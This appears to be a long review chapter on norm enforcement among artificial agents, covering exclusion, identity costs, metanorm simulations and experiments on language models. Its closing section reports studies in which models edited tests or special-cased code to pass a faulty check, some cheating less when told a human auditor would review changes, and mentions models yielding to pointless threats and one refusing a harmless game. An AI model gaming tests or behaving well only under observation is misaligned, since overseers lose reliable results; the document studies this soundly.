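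Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model explains how a threat to exclude someone can be credible even though carrying it out can hurt the group. The model uses a game with a known last round, where cooperation normally collapses. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody can lose future cooperation by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The model adds a vote before each round. A single vote is enough to exclude a player for that round, after which the player may return. Each player gains more from cooperation in a larger group, but when nobody cooperates, group size makes no difference, so excluding someone doesn't hurt the remaining players.

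This last assumption lets the group use the final round to deter cheating. Since nobody will cooperate in that round, the members lose nothing by excluding somebody from it. They are therefore willing to exclude anyone who cheated in the round before, and players who foresee this cooperate until the final round. Excluding somebody in an earlier round does harm the remaining members. But the strategy also requires them to exclude anyone who fails to vote against a cheater, anyone who fails to vote against that person, and so on. A lenient voter would bear this penalty alone, while the whole group would share the benefit of keeping the cheater.

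The result requires players to prefer membership to exclusion even when nobody in the group cooperates, and by more than they would save by cheating. The payoffs in our example do not meet this condition. In the second-to-last round, an agent that violates the norm gets 5 and then 0 outside the group, while one that complies gets 3 and then 1 among members who no longer upload. Violating yields a total of 5 and complying yields 4, so even an agent that gives both rounds equal weight does better by violating. Exclusion would deter it only if *u* were −1 or lower, for instance because an excluded agent has to keep paying for a server it can no longer use. File-sharing agents that know when the network will close may therefore start to cheat well before that date.

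Excluding somebody must also cost the voters nothing. If it had a direct cost, like the taxes that pay for a prison, nobody would bear it in the last round, and the threat would then fail in the earlier rounds too. If the members instead gained directly, for example by seizing the property of those they expel, they might expel people who had done nothing wrong. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen observe that businesses competing to sell the same product would usually be glad to lose a rival, so the difficulty there is to prevent unprovoked exclusion. Trading agents that vote on each other's access to a market would have the same incentive to exclude rivals.

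The proposed remedy for small costs is "a little morality", a small payoff from voting against a violator, which makes the cooperative outcome the only equilibrium. In a program, this can be just a small extra term in the objective. If checking a list and blocking a violator lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1, a term worth 0.2 is enough. To make the agent upload regardless of what others did, the term would have to be worth at least 2. In an open system, though, an operator can delete the term and leave the enforcement to others.

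A group may also delegate punishment, the burdensome part of enforcement. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen suggest that workers report a colleague who shirks, which loses them almost nothing, and that the manager carries out the punishment. Members of a file-sharing network could similarly report violators to whoever issues the accounts. The reports matter only if members trust the issuer to act on them.

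Exclusion can also enforce a harmful norm. In another example by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, six players choose in each of two rounds between a harmful custom and a better alternative. Each player gets 100 in a round if all choose the alternative, and 25 if all follow the custom. Without exclusion, they always choose the alternative and earn 200 each. With exclusion, there is a second equilibrium in which they follow the custom in the first round and choose the alternative in the second, earning 125 each. No player breaks the custom, because doing so would bring 40 in the first round and then a loss of 150 as an outcast. The players thus enforce a custom that hurts all of them, and replacing them with programs that calculate correctly would not help.

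### Making exclusion hold

The most direct remedy for cheap identities is to charge for them. At *d* = 0.9, an entry fee of 2.22 deters the violator in our example, so the other members can trust newcomers from the first day. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee also keeps out players who would gain little from joining. For example, an agent that wants only one file, worth 1 to it, will not pay 2.22. Like a fine, an entry fee deters only an agent or operator that gives weight to money.

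Friedman and Resnick also discuss pseudonyms that users get for free but cannot replace, and describe a way to issue them with standard encryption techniques. Someone must still check that each participant gets only one. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach with the potential to eliminate false identities, but Douceur gives no method for making this check. In practice the check is done manually or in person, which can be expensive and slow in a large system. The authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

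Ford and Strauss propose "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each receives one online persona. A program cannot attend, so its identity must be tied to a person who did. An operator with 50 agents would have to run them all under one persona and could lose access for all 50 if one of them misbehaved. That gives her a strong reason to supervise them, but an honest operator would also face a severe penalty for a single faulty agent.

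Leibo and colleagues discuss giving agents their own non-transferable identifiers. A registrar would tie each identifier to the agent's human operator, if it has one. They particularly want to prevent a market in credentials that certify somebody as human, because sanctioned agents would want to buy them and poor people might sell theirs. The companies that run large language models could check an agent's credentials against a register of sanctioned agents before serving it. Since there are few such companies, an excluded language model agent would have much worse alternatives. But an operator who can run a model on her own computers does not need their permission, so the threat is strongest for agents that rely on models their operators cannot get in any other way.

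Another proposal is to record which agent created which. In the blockchain schemes that Leibo and colleagues describe, a new agent's entry permanently includes its creator's address. Other agents can then treat a violator's copy as a violator, or a sanctioned operator may be allowed to create new agents only on probation. This is better than imposing dues on every new agent, because others can trust an agent of known and respectable origin from the start, and only the descendants of violators face poor treatment.

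But such a record contains only the parentage that somebody has declared, so an operator can copy a banned agent's files to another machine and have a friend register the copy as new. Agents of unknown origin therefore have to pay dues as well, or violators would hide their parentage to avoid them. Leibo and colleagues would make this evasion harder by requiring a new agent to find a supervisor and an organisation willing to accept it and to share the consequences if it did harm. Supervisors and organisations might well refuse agents that cannot explain where they came from, including some honest ones.

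Finally, a network can penalise members that deal with excluded agents, since one willing partner can be all that an excluded agent needs. Leibo and colleagues compare this to outlawry, in which medieval courts withdrew the law's protection from an offender. In their version, any agent that serves an outlaw risks sanctions itself. Suppose a member without a partner in some round could earn 3 by trading with an excluded agent, but would lose its own membership, worth 27 to it, if caught. A chance of detection above one in nine (about 11%) is then enough to deter it.

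A metanorm requires members to punish those who fail to punish violators. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues object that this only moves the problem up a level, because members may not enforce the metanorm either. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen avoid the regress by making every failure to exclude, at any level, a ground for exclusion. A program can easily follow such a rule if it can observe who has refused whom. In a large network it often can't, and a member may unknowingly serve an outlaw who has taken a new name. If the rule penalizes such mistakes too, cautious members will refuse all strangers.

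### Exclusion without deterrence

Exclusion also incapacitates, so it can protect the group even from an agent that it does not deter. An agent with an outside option of 3, for example, is not deterred, so it violates the norm and its partner gets 0 instead of 3. If the members ignore the violation, some partner loses 3 in every later round as well. Excluding the agent prevents those later losses.

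Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues present exclusion mainly as a way to stop violators from doing more harm. In a file-sharing network that used their technique, they write, repeated violators would eventually lose access and could no longer harm the others. This is easier to achieve than deterrence, but it protects only the group that expels the agent. The agent can behave the same way in another network unless the networks share their lists of expelled agents.

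Incapacitation also fails if the violator can return unrecognised, though having to obtain a new identity may slow it down even if this does not deter it. If a new identity takes a week to obtain, an operator who holds one at a time can harm the members at most once a week, even if she does not mind the wait, but an operator who has registered a hundred in advance can harm them a hundred times before she has to wait.

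## Simulations of punishment and exclusion among artificial agents

The previous calculations describe agents that know the odds and choose whatever benefits them most. In a simulation, researchers can instead give programs fixed behaviors, let many of them interact, and see which behaviors last. Robert Axelrod published such a simulation in 1986. He wanted to explain how norms of cooperation arise and collapse among people, but his agents were simple programs. Multiagent systems researchers have tested and extended his model ever since.

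### Axelrod's norms game

*Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) simulates a game in which 20 agents each get one chance per round to break a norm, or "defect". A defector gains 3 and each of the other 19 agents loses 1. If nobody defects, everyone gets 0, and if all defect, everyone gets 3 − 19 = −16. Each of the other agents sees a given defection with probability *S*, which the computer draws at random between 0 and 1 for every chance to defect. An agent that sees a defection may punish the defector, in which case the punisher loses 2 and the defector loses 9.

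Each agent has two fixed traits, boldness and vengefulness. Boldness is how much risk of being seen the agent will accept, so it defects whenever that risk, *S*, is lower than its boldness. Vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. Each trait has one of eight values (0, 1/7, 2/7, ..., 1).

After four rounds, a new generation replaces the old one. Agents whose total payoff is at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of themselves, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Three binary digits encode each trait, and every digit has a 1% chance of flipping when an agent is copied. Axelrod did not specify how he kept the population at 20, so Galan and Izquierdo add or remove agents at random.

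No agent in this game weighs the size of the penalty. Bold agents score badly and leave fewer copies, so any decline in defections results from selection rather than deterrence.

The loss of 9 is an assumption too. It could represent a blow, a fine or lost downloads, and the simulation would run the same way. If an agent's objective gave no weight to a penalty, the loss would have to be 0. Defecting would then gain 3 whatever the others did, and bold agents would take over. The game can therefore show what happens among agents when punishment lowers their payoffs, but it can't be used to determine which punishments would affect a given program.

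Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations and got three completely different outcomes. But he correctly concluded that the agents would end up bold and unwilling to punish. An agent loses 2 points each time it punishes, while everyone benefits if defectors become rarer, so agents that leave punishment to others usually score higher. As these agents multiply, punishment becomes rarer and boldness becomes safer.

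### Metanorms and their collapse

Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who see a defection and let it pass. Each of the 18 agents other than the defector and the lenient agent sees the leniency with the same probability *S* as the defection. Punishing leniency also takes 2 from the punisher and 9 from the target, and the same vengefulness trait determines how likely an agent is to punish. The norm was established in all five of Axelrod's runs. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defections "if the initial conditions are favourable enough".

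Galan and Izquierdo had more computing power than Axelrod, so they could run each version 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm nearly always collapsed without the metanorm. Adding the metanorm almost always put the norm in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but the norm still usually collapsed in the long run. The initial conditions made no lasting difference, because random copying errors can eventually take the population from any state to any other.

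To see why the norm is fragile, suppose that every agent but one is fully vengeful. The lenient agent saves 2 when it sees a defection and doesn't punish it. Each of 18 others catches it with probability *S* and takes 9 from it, so its expected loss is 18 × 9 × *S* = 162*S*. The agent gains from leniency when *S* is below 2/162, or about 1.2%. While agents are bold, many defections are easy to see and lenient agents get caught. But once the norm is well established, the few remaining defections are ones that almost nobody will see, and leniency towards them is equally hard to see.

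When nobody defects, vengefulness doesn't affect anyone's score, so it can drift up or down by chance as agents are copied. If it is low when an agent next defects, the defector escapes punishment and boldness spreads.

Galan and Izquierdo also changed the metanorms game in several ways, none of which seems to alter the basic idea.

| Change | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Copying errors ten times rarer | It collapsed much sooner, and the collapse was more lasting |
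| Penalty for leniency, and the loss to whoever imposes it, cut to a tenth | It collapsed quickly and did not recover |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | It held in almost all runs |
| Agents copied after winning contests between random pairs | It collapsed quickly and almost certainly |

A larger temptation keeps some boldness in the population, and the resulting defections expose agents that fail to punish. This accounts for the third result, which seems odd because a larger temptation ought to make a norm harder to keep. Copying depends on how an agent scores relative to the others. If all are vengeful, a defector gains 3 while the others lose 1, which puts it 4 ahead. Its expected loss from punishment is 19 × 9 × *S* = 171*S*, while each of the others has an expected loss of 2*S* from punishing it. Defecting therefore pays up to *S* = 4/169, or about 2.4%. With a gain of 10,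 the limit rises to 11/169, or about 6.5%, which is high enough for others to notice leniency more often. Copying errors have a similar effect by continually producing bold agents that test the norm.

A designer could borrow this idea by having test agents occasionally break the norm to find members that have stopped enforcing it. The simulations did not include this measure, and it would work only if somebody acted on the results.

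The original penalties are also extreme. An agent can gain at most 3 in a round by defecting, but can lose up to 171 for its own defection and 3,078 for leniency towards others. Galan and Izquierdo consider the smaller penalty for leniency more realistic. They quote Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi, who observed that people may grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting but seldom at those who failed to complain about it. That observation is about people, and a designer could write harsher rules for programs, but somebody would still have to apply them.

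Galan and Izquierdo accept that the million generations are sometimes irrelevant, since few human societies keep the same rules for that long. But they point out that a generation doesn't represent a fixed amount of real time. For software it could be very short. If the agents in a file-sharing network revised their strategies every minute, they would complete a million generations in less than two years.

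Researchers disagree about whether the metanorm works only if one trait governs both kinds of punishment. Galan and Izquierdo think one trait is necessary, because otherwise agents that keep the norm without enforcing it would do better than agents that enforce it. *The evolution of metanorms*, another replication, generally supported Axelrod's results but did not find that the two kinds had to be linked. This matters for the file-sharing network because an operator can easily write an agent that punishes non-sharers but not those who let them off.

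### Neighbours, budgets and paid monitors

Axelrod's agents can all watch each other, whereas a member of a peer-to-peer network deals with only a few others. In *Norm Establishment via Metanorms in Network Topologies*, Mahmoud, Keppens and colleagues therefore placed the agents in a network. A defection harms only the defector's neighbours, and only they can see and punish it. An agent can punish another for failing to punish a defector only if it can observe both of them. Agents that score badly adjust their boldness and vengefulness by comparing themselves with their neighbours, rather than being replaced by copies of higher-scoring agents.

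In one set of runs, 51 agents formed a ring, each linked to its nearest neighbours on both sides. With one neighbour on each side, agents rarely defected but also rarely punished. Mahmoud and colleagues call this unstable, because a defector would probably go unpunished. Vengefulness increased with the number of neighbours until each agent was linked to about 30 others, 15 on each side, which is more than half the population. It hardly changed after that.

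They then fixed the number of neighbours at three on each side and enlarged the ring from 51 agents to 1,001. This made no difference to boldness or vengefulness. So the members of a very large network could supervise one another roughly as villagers do, if they dealt regularly with the same few neighbours and those neighbours also dealt with one another.

When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced some links between neighbouring agents with links to random agents elsewhere, vengefulness fell, and with enough random links it fell further in larger populations than in smaller ones. They attribute this to agents having to support the norm in several distant places at once. Random links probably also make leniency harder to punish, since fewer agents can see both a defector and the neighbour that let it off. Boldness stayed close to zero in all these runs, so counting only defections would not have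 revealed that enforcement had weakened.

In some networks, a few members have very many links while many others have few. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found that this uneven distribution made it difficult for metanorms to work, but that violations disappeared when agents adapted their policies as they went along.

Punishment also uses up resources. In the file-sharing network, bandwidth used to slow down a non-sharer is not available for downloads. Mahmoud, Miles and Luck, in *Cooperation Emergence under Resource-Constrained Peer Punishment*, observe that most models give agents unlimited resources for punishment. When they limited these resources in a modified metanorms game, norms emerged in only a few cases.

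A network could instead pay for enforcement. In *Incentive compatible mechanisms for norm monitoring in open multi-agent systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) design systems in which agents earn scrip, an internal currency, by watching others for violations. The scrip comes from fees that members pay for the system's services rather than from fines, which may be impossible to collect from agents that can leave and return under another identity. Alechina and colleagues show that in some cases this leads to perfect monitoring and no violations.

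Scrip, like other money, motivates only agents that need it, so an agent with more than it could ever spend would have no reason to monitor.

All this assumes that the norm is worth enforcing. Centola and colleagues (2005) simulated a norm that a few true believers support and the vast majority oppose. Each agent decides whether to comply and whether to make others comply. Support for the norm does not spread if every agent can see all the others, but if agents see only their immediate neighbours, the norm can take hold in one place and spread from there. Unexpectedly, the norm was less likely to spread this way when there were more true believers, or more links between distant parts of the network.

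Close local ties help neighbours enforce a useful norm in the simulations by Mahmoud and colleagues, but they also let an unpopular norm survive in those by Centola and colleagues. A designer who wants neighbours to supervise each other should also give agents a way to find out what the wider population thinks of the norm.

### Exclusion step by step

Exclusion seems better suited to programs than the punishments in Axelrod's game, because the only harm it has to do is to withhold help. In his doctoral thesis, *Decentralised Enforcement in Multiagent Networks* (2010), Perreau de Pinninck Bas arrives at exclusion by asking what an artificial agent needs. He lists energy, time, information, and physical resources such as processors, memory and bandwidth. He argues that bandwidth is the only physical resource one agent can give another, unless agents move between computers, so his sanction is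 to refuse to pass on an agent's messages. Loneliness is the only human emotion for which he finds a rough equivalent in agents, since they need others to reach their goals.

The model he developed with Carles Sierra and Marco Schorlemmer makes such a refusal possible by requiring agents to find their partners through other agents. Suppose agent A has a link to B, B to C, and C to D.

1. **Finding a path.** A asks B for possible partners. B names C, C names D, and A chooses D.
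2. **Interacting.** A and D exchange encrypted messages through B and C, who cannot read them. Either partner may refuse to take part.
3. **Gossip.** A breaks the norm, for instance by sending a file that is larger than the rules allow. D can then reveal the decrypted message to the mediators, B and C. They encrypt it again and compare it with the message they passed on earlier, so D cannot invent a violation.
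4. **Blocking.** B now knows that A is a violator. When A next asks for partners, B names nobody. It also stops naming A to others who are looking for a partner.

When agent B blocks agent A for a violation, A loses access to everyone it could reach only through B. Once all its neighbours have blocked it, A cannot deal with anyone. No vote is needed, and each agent decides for itself whether to readmit A.

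Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues distinguish four kinds of enforcement in this process. Avoiding means refusing to interact with a known violator, and informing means telling the mediators. Blocking, in their narrower sense, means giving an agent no partners, and protecting means not offering that agent as a partner to others.

### Who gains when violators are shut out

An earlier version of the model, from 2008, simulated 100 agents for 1,000 rounds. It used three network shapes and repeated each setting 50 times. Some agents violated the norm, some complied and enforced it, and others complied without enforcing it.

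Tree-shaped networks gave the best protection. In a tree, only one path connects any two agents, so a single enforcer on that path can keep a violator away from a whole branch. In other networks, the violator may be able to take another path around the enforcer.

As the number of enforcers grew, compliant agents that did not enforce the norm suffered more violations, presumably because violators that could no longer reach the enforcers turned to agents that still accepted them. Avoiding these violations gives an agent a selfish reason to enforce the norm. The first version of Axelrod's game lacks this incentive, because an agent that never punishes is protected as well as the others and doesn't lose any payoff by punishing.

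The violators also came to deal mainly with each other. Agents did better by complying than by violating only when the share of enforcers exceeded a threshold. Below it, a violator could still find enough victims to make up for the partners it had lost, so its outside option was too good for exclusion to deter it. A network that introduces exclusion gradually may therefore at first shift violations from some members to others without giving violators a reason to stop.

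### An upper limit on violations

Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues later proved that enforcement can limit the total number of violations, however long the network runs. If every agent avoids known violators, two agents can have at most one interaction in which either breaks the norm, because afterwards one of them will refuse. With *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 agents. (The worked example in their paper gives 9,900, which counts every pair twice.)

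If every agent uses all four kinds of enforcement, the number of violations cannot exceed twice the number of links. Each violator can break the norm at most once through each neighbour, because that neighbour then learns of the violation and closes the path. A network of 100 agents with 500 links can therefore have at most 1,000 violations. If only 10 of the agents are violators and each has 10 neighbours, the limit is 100, compared with 990 when agents merely avoid violators.

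Without informing, blocking and protecting don't lower the limit, because a clever violator can begin with distant partners, whose mediators never learn of its violations, and leave its own neighbours until last. Informing alone doesn't lower the limit either, because mediators that know of a violation still pass on the violator's requests.

The limit also depends on how many links an agent has. An agent with 50 neighbours can break the norm five times as often as one with 10 before it runs out of paths. If agents are linked to more than half of the population on average, simple avoidance gives a lower limit than the full set of measures, so spreading and storing information about violations has no benefit.

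The proof assumes that all agents enforce the norm, even those that break it. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues estimate that if only the 90 compliant agents enforced it, those agents would suffer at most 900 violations when avoiding violators and about 90 when using all four measures. Agents that do not enforce the norm have no such guarantee.

### When violators learn who the enforcers are

Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues ran 552,960 simulations of mixed populations, with 10 to 200 agents in four kinds of network. They measured the percentage of opportunities in which violators managed to break the norm. Raising the share of enforcers from 10% to 50% lowered this rate by about 18 percentage points. Protecting lowered it by 7.4 points, blocking by 3.1, and informing by only 0.3.

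Trees now did worst, with a violation rate about 13 points higher than in random networks, which did best. In half of the settings, violators noted which agents reported violations and avoided them in future. An agent near the top of a tree lies on many paths and receives many of these reports. In the earlier simulations, only enforcers could use such a position, but here a violator could use it to identify the enforcers.

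Gossip had the same drawback. It lowered the violation rate by 1.2 points when there were fewer rounds than agents, because enforcers quickly found out about violators. It raised the rate by 0.4 points when there were more rounds than agents, because by then violators had identified the enforcers. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest that agents should inform only those they trust, or only during the first rounds. They also advise against tree networks unless the builder controls every agent that has others below it.

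A small and plausible change in violators' behaviour turned the best network into the worst, so a designer should not choose a network shape from simulations in which violators never adapt. Even in the later simulations, violators adapted in only one way. They did not, for example, block enforcers or behave well towards agents likely to block them.

### Assumptions that help exclusion

Exclusion is easier in the model than it would be in an open network, partly because gossip is always true, since mediators can check it. They can do this when a violation is visible in the message itself, such as a file that is too large, but not when the complaint is that an agent gave bad advice, because two honest agents might disagree. In his thesis, Perreau de Pinninck Bas addresses this harder case with reputation methods meant to withstand common attacks.

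The links never change and no new agents join, so a violator can't ask a stranger for a new link or come back under another name. If it could come back under another name, the limit would apply to each identity separately, and a violator with 10 neighbours could break the norm 10 more times whenever it returned. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest treating new links as "high risk", meaning agents would deal with a newcomer but not show it their other neighbours until it had earned their trust.

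The simulations also assume that blocking takes enforcers no effort. In practice an agent has to remember past violators and check the list before it answers a request, and Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues admit that some agents may prefer not to do this work. Blocking can also harm innocent agents. If an enforcer is the only connection between two parts of a network, its refusal to name a violating neighbour may cut compliant agents off from each other. A violator in that position could threaten to split the network unless the others left it alone.

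The violators break the norm as often as their programs allow until nobody will deal with them, so the falling violation rates are evidence only of incapacitation. To test deterrence, a simulation would need agents that can expect exclusion and change their behaviour to avoid it. Its result would still depend on how large a loss the researcher assigned to exclusion.

### Simulated guilt

In *Noe* (2021), Sz-Ting Tzeng, Nirav Ajmeri and Munindar Singh modeled some of the feelings that machines lack. Before acting, each agent considers the emotions that would follow from keeping or breaking a norm. These emotions also affect how agents enforce the norm on each other. In the simulations, this ability made agents comply more and improved the society's welfare.

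The deterrence condition suggests why guilt could be so useful in a program. An agent always detects its own violations, so the chance of detection is 1. When others detect violations a quarter of the time, the file-sharing agent that gains 10 downloads by not sharing needs a penalty of 40, but a guilt term worth 10 is enough. No other agent has to watch it or give up anything to punish it, which removes the problem that metanorms were meant to solve.

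But these benefits follow from a term that the programmer put into the agent. The simulation shows what a society of such agents would be like, though it is not evidence that an agent without the term would feel or act the same way.

### Learning a norm from public sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (2023), Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues study reinforcement learning agents that train separately. The agents have no access to each other's rewards or strategies, but they can see every time one agent sanctions another. Each agent has a component that learns from these sanctions to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and it receives an extra reward for punishing in line with the group.

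Social norms emerged among these agents and, under some conditions, helped the group achieve better results. The designers had to supply only the motive to punish, not the behaviour to be punished. Supplying the motive avoided the problem that makes the norm collapse in Axelrod's game, where agents lose by punishing others. In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model of exclusion, a "little morality" provides this motive.

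Public sanctions also help with the slow learning described earlier, in which an agent has to be penalized before a penalty can influence it. By watching others, a learner can find out what the group disapproves of before being punished itself, though not whether the norm is good. If the group starts out punishing something harmless, agents rewarded for agreeing with the group may keep punishing it.

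### Punishment that announces the norm

A sanction can include an explicit message as well as a loss. Villatoro and Andrighetto's simulated agents, described earlier, treat blame as a sign that a norm is important in their group. With the economist Jordi Brandts and others, they tested the same idea on people in *Punish and Voice* (2013). Their laboratory experiments compared material punishment, messages about the norm, and both together. Using both led to higher and more stable cooperation than using either alone, at a lower cost to the group.

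They also ran a simulation whose agents weigh costs and benefits together with how prominent the norm is. Its results were consistent with those of the experiments, which supports the idea that people respond to a punishment partly because of what they learn from it about the norm. The experiments cannot support the same conclusion about artificial agents, because all the participants were human.

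A message could still help a learning agent that cannot tell which of its many recent actions led to a penalty. If the other members refuse its requests and tell it "you did not share", the agent may start sharing after fewer penalties, provided it can use that information.

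## Experiments with language model agents

Programmers decided how much each penalty mattered to the simulated agents. Language models learned from human text, so they may respond to penalties that nobody programmed them to avoid. Researchers have tested this by threatening models, offering them money and letting them punish one another.

A threat can change what a model does without deterring it. Suppose that the prompt of a file-sharing agent includes the sentence "Members who do not share lose 50 downloads", and the agent shares. There are at least three possible explanations:

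- **Deterrence:** it expects to lose more by not sharing than it would gain.
- **Imitation:** it reproduces a pattern from its training text, in which people often give in to threats.
- **Implied instruction:** it infers that whoever wrote the prompt wants it to share, and it obeys because its developer trained it to be helpful.

An enforcer needs to know which explanation is right. A larger penalty works better on an agent that weighs losses, but an imitator may respond more to a frightening word than to a large number. An agent that follows implied instructions may share without any penalty, and stop sharing as soon as its operator's instructions discourage it.

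### Stipulated pain

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had nine models play a game with a single move. Each model was told to get as many points as possible, then picked 1, 2 or 3 and got that many points. In a control version, every model picked 3 in all 50 runs. The researchers then added to the prompt that picking 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain", though nothing was actually done to models that picked it. Some prompts gave the pain's intensity as a number from 1 to 10, and others used a phrase, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating".

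In the deterrence condition, *g* is 1 and the pain is certain. A model that switches from 3 to 2 at some level of pain gives up one point to avoid it, so it chooses as if that pain outweighed the point.

| Model | Pain given as a number | Pain given as a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Switched past a threshold | Switched past a threshold |
| Command R+ | Switched past a threshold | Switched, but took the points again at "excruciating" |
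| GPT-4o | Switched past a threshold | Avoided pain more as it rose, with no clear switch |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly avoided pain at every level | Avoided pain at every level |
| Claude 3 Opus | Avoided pain at every level | Avoided pain at every level, sometimes by refusing to play |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 | Avoided pain at every level | Avoided pain at every level |
| LLaMA 3.1-405b | Avoided pain more as it rose | Took the points at every level |
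| LLaMA 3.1-8b | Avoided pain slightly more as it rose | No significant trend |

The models that switched past a threshold behaved as a deterred agent would, because their choice depended on the size of the penalty. They also acted against the game's stated goal, so they were not simply following instructions. But Command R+ accepted "excruciating" pain after avoiding milder kinds, and Claude 3 Opus refused to play far more often at "extremely intense" than at "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues suspect that these models did not understand which phrases described worse pain. If so, the models could hardly have weighed the pain against points.

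Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training explains why some models avoided even the mildest pain. One of Claude 3 Opus's refusals read, "I will not engage with or encourage acts involving self-harm or pain". This looks more like following a standing instruction from the developer than fearing a penalty.

The paper also describes a version of the imitation explanation in which a model represents how strongly pain motivates people and uses this to produce human-like choices, without pain motivating the model itself. Keeling and colleagues leave open whether this explanation is right, and they do not present the game as a test for feelings.

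The stakes in the game are also very low. An enforcer would want to know whether a model still avoids the pain when doing so means giving up 300 points, and testing a wider range of payoffs could show this.

These models are from 2024 or earlier, and later versions of the game have given less orderly results. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. It never picked 3 in the 500 runs that gave the pain's intensity as a number, and picked it only twice in the 400 runs that used a phrase, so the faintest pain had about the same effect as the worst. When picking 2 brought pleasure instead, the model picked it in 98% of runs if the intensity was a number but in fewer than 1% if it was a phrase, a larger difference than a stable liking for pleasure would produce.

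Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced pain with things that can happen to a program, including reduced computing capacity, restricted capabilities, shutdown and deletion. They examined 48 combinations of a model and a consequence. In 23 of them the model's choices changed with the severity of the consequence, but only 5 showed what the researchers considered a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed no trade-off at all. (Those are the abstract's figures. The introduction puts the coherent share slightly lower, at 8.3%.)

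The researchers also varied whether the game would continue. An agent playing for points has reason to avoid shutdown only if more rounds remain. The models' choices did not fit this reasoning. So even a penalty that would work on a planning program did not reliably deter these models when it was only stated in a prompt.

### Threats and offers of money

A social media post claimed that language models give better answers if the user promises a tip. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested this on 11 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and solving simple math problems. They used the version of GPT-3.5 that ran ChatGPT at the time and three sizes of Llama 2. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the four models.

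| What the prompt adds | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.8 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| A refusal to tip | 35.3 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| A $1 tip for a perfect answer | 52.0 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| A $1,000 tip for a perfect answer | 47.8 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

None of the models could have received a tip, and all of them did worse when offered $1,000 than when offered $1. If they had been working for money, they should have done at least as well for the larger sum. The largest Llama did better when the user refused to tip than when the user offered any amount. Only the smallest model gained much from the offers, but its accuracy also rose to 49.4% when the researchers rephrased the question as a command, so its improvement probably had more to do with the wording than with money.

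Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tried similar offers and threats on somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models rated, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do a task. A promised reward of $1,000 and a threat of punishment each raised the ratings. When the models had to choose between two tasks, they also picked a task more often if it came with the reward or the threat.

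The models' choice is odd in the case of the threat. If the punishment is for doing the task badly, an agent that wants to avoid it should choose the other task. The choice makes more sense if the models took the threat as a sign that somebody particularly wanted this task done.

A warning about losing money consistently made answers longer, but the rewards and threats did not reliably improve quality. Calling the task futile or meaningless reliably made the work worse. The futility prompt included the words "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try.

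*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives more direct evidence for imitation. In preliminary experiments, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, and did so as often as they gave in to ordinary ones. An agent that weighed its losses would ignore a pointless threat, because *L* is zero. The researchers had to add instructions to stop the models from giving in to these threats. They suspect that training text contains very few pointless threats, and that those it does contain usually work. However, some other models seemed never to give in to any threat, so not all language models behave this way.

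### Auditors, shutdown and a clear instruction

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested much newer models on work that they could not complete honestly. The models had to write 20 short programs, each with a specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. One program, for example, had to recognise palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The prompt told the model to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, but also that a program would be accepted only if it passed all five. An attempt counted as cheating if the model edited the tests or changed its program to satisfy the faulty one.

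Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Some prompts pressured the models to succeed by threatening them with shutdown. If the three models that cheated had treated shutdown as a loss, the threat should have made them cheat more, but they cheated in 67% of attempts with the threat and 68% without any pressure. Prompts that described repeated failure and criticism raised the rate to 86%.

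Other prompts warned that every change would be "logged and reviewed by a human auditor after the task". This raises *p*, the chance of detection in the deterrence condition, but the prompts did not mention a penalty. The warning had no statistically reliable effect across the five models in the main test after Ozer and Nti corrected for multiple tests. An exploratory comparison that includes two models they added later shows large differences between models.

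| Model | Cheating without the warning | Cheating with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have expected some harm from being caught. They may also have taken the warning as a hint that the user disliked such changes, or behaved better under observation because people in their training text do.

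The models' stated reasons do not help us choose between these explanations. In a separate part of the study, the models read about workplace dilemmas and explained why they would not take an improper shortcut. DeepSeek and Qwen sometimes mentioned the risk of getting caught, yet the auditor did not affect how they programmed. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave moral reasons and never gave deterrence as its main one, but it cheated in most of its programming attempts and did so less often when it expected an auditor.

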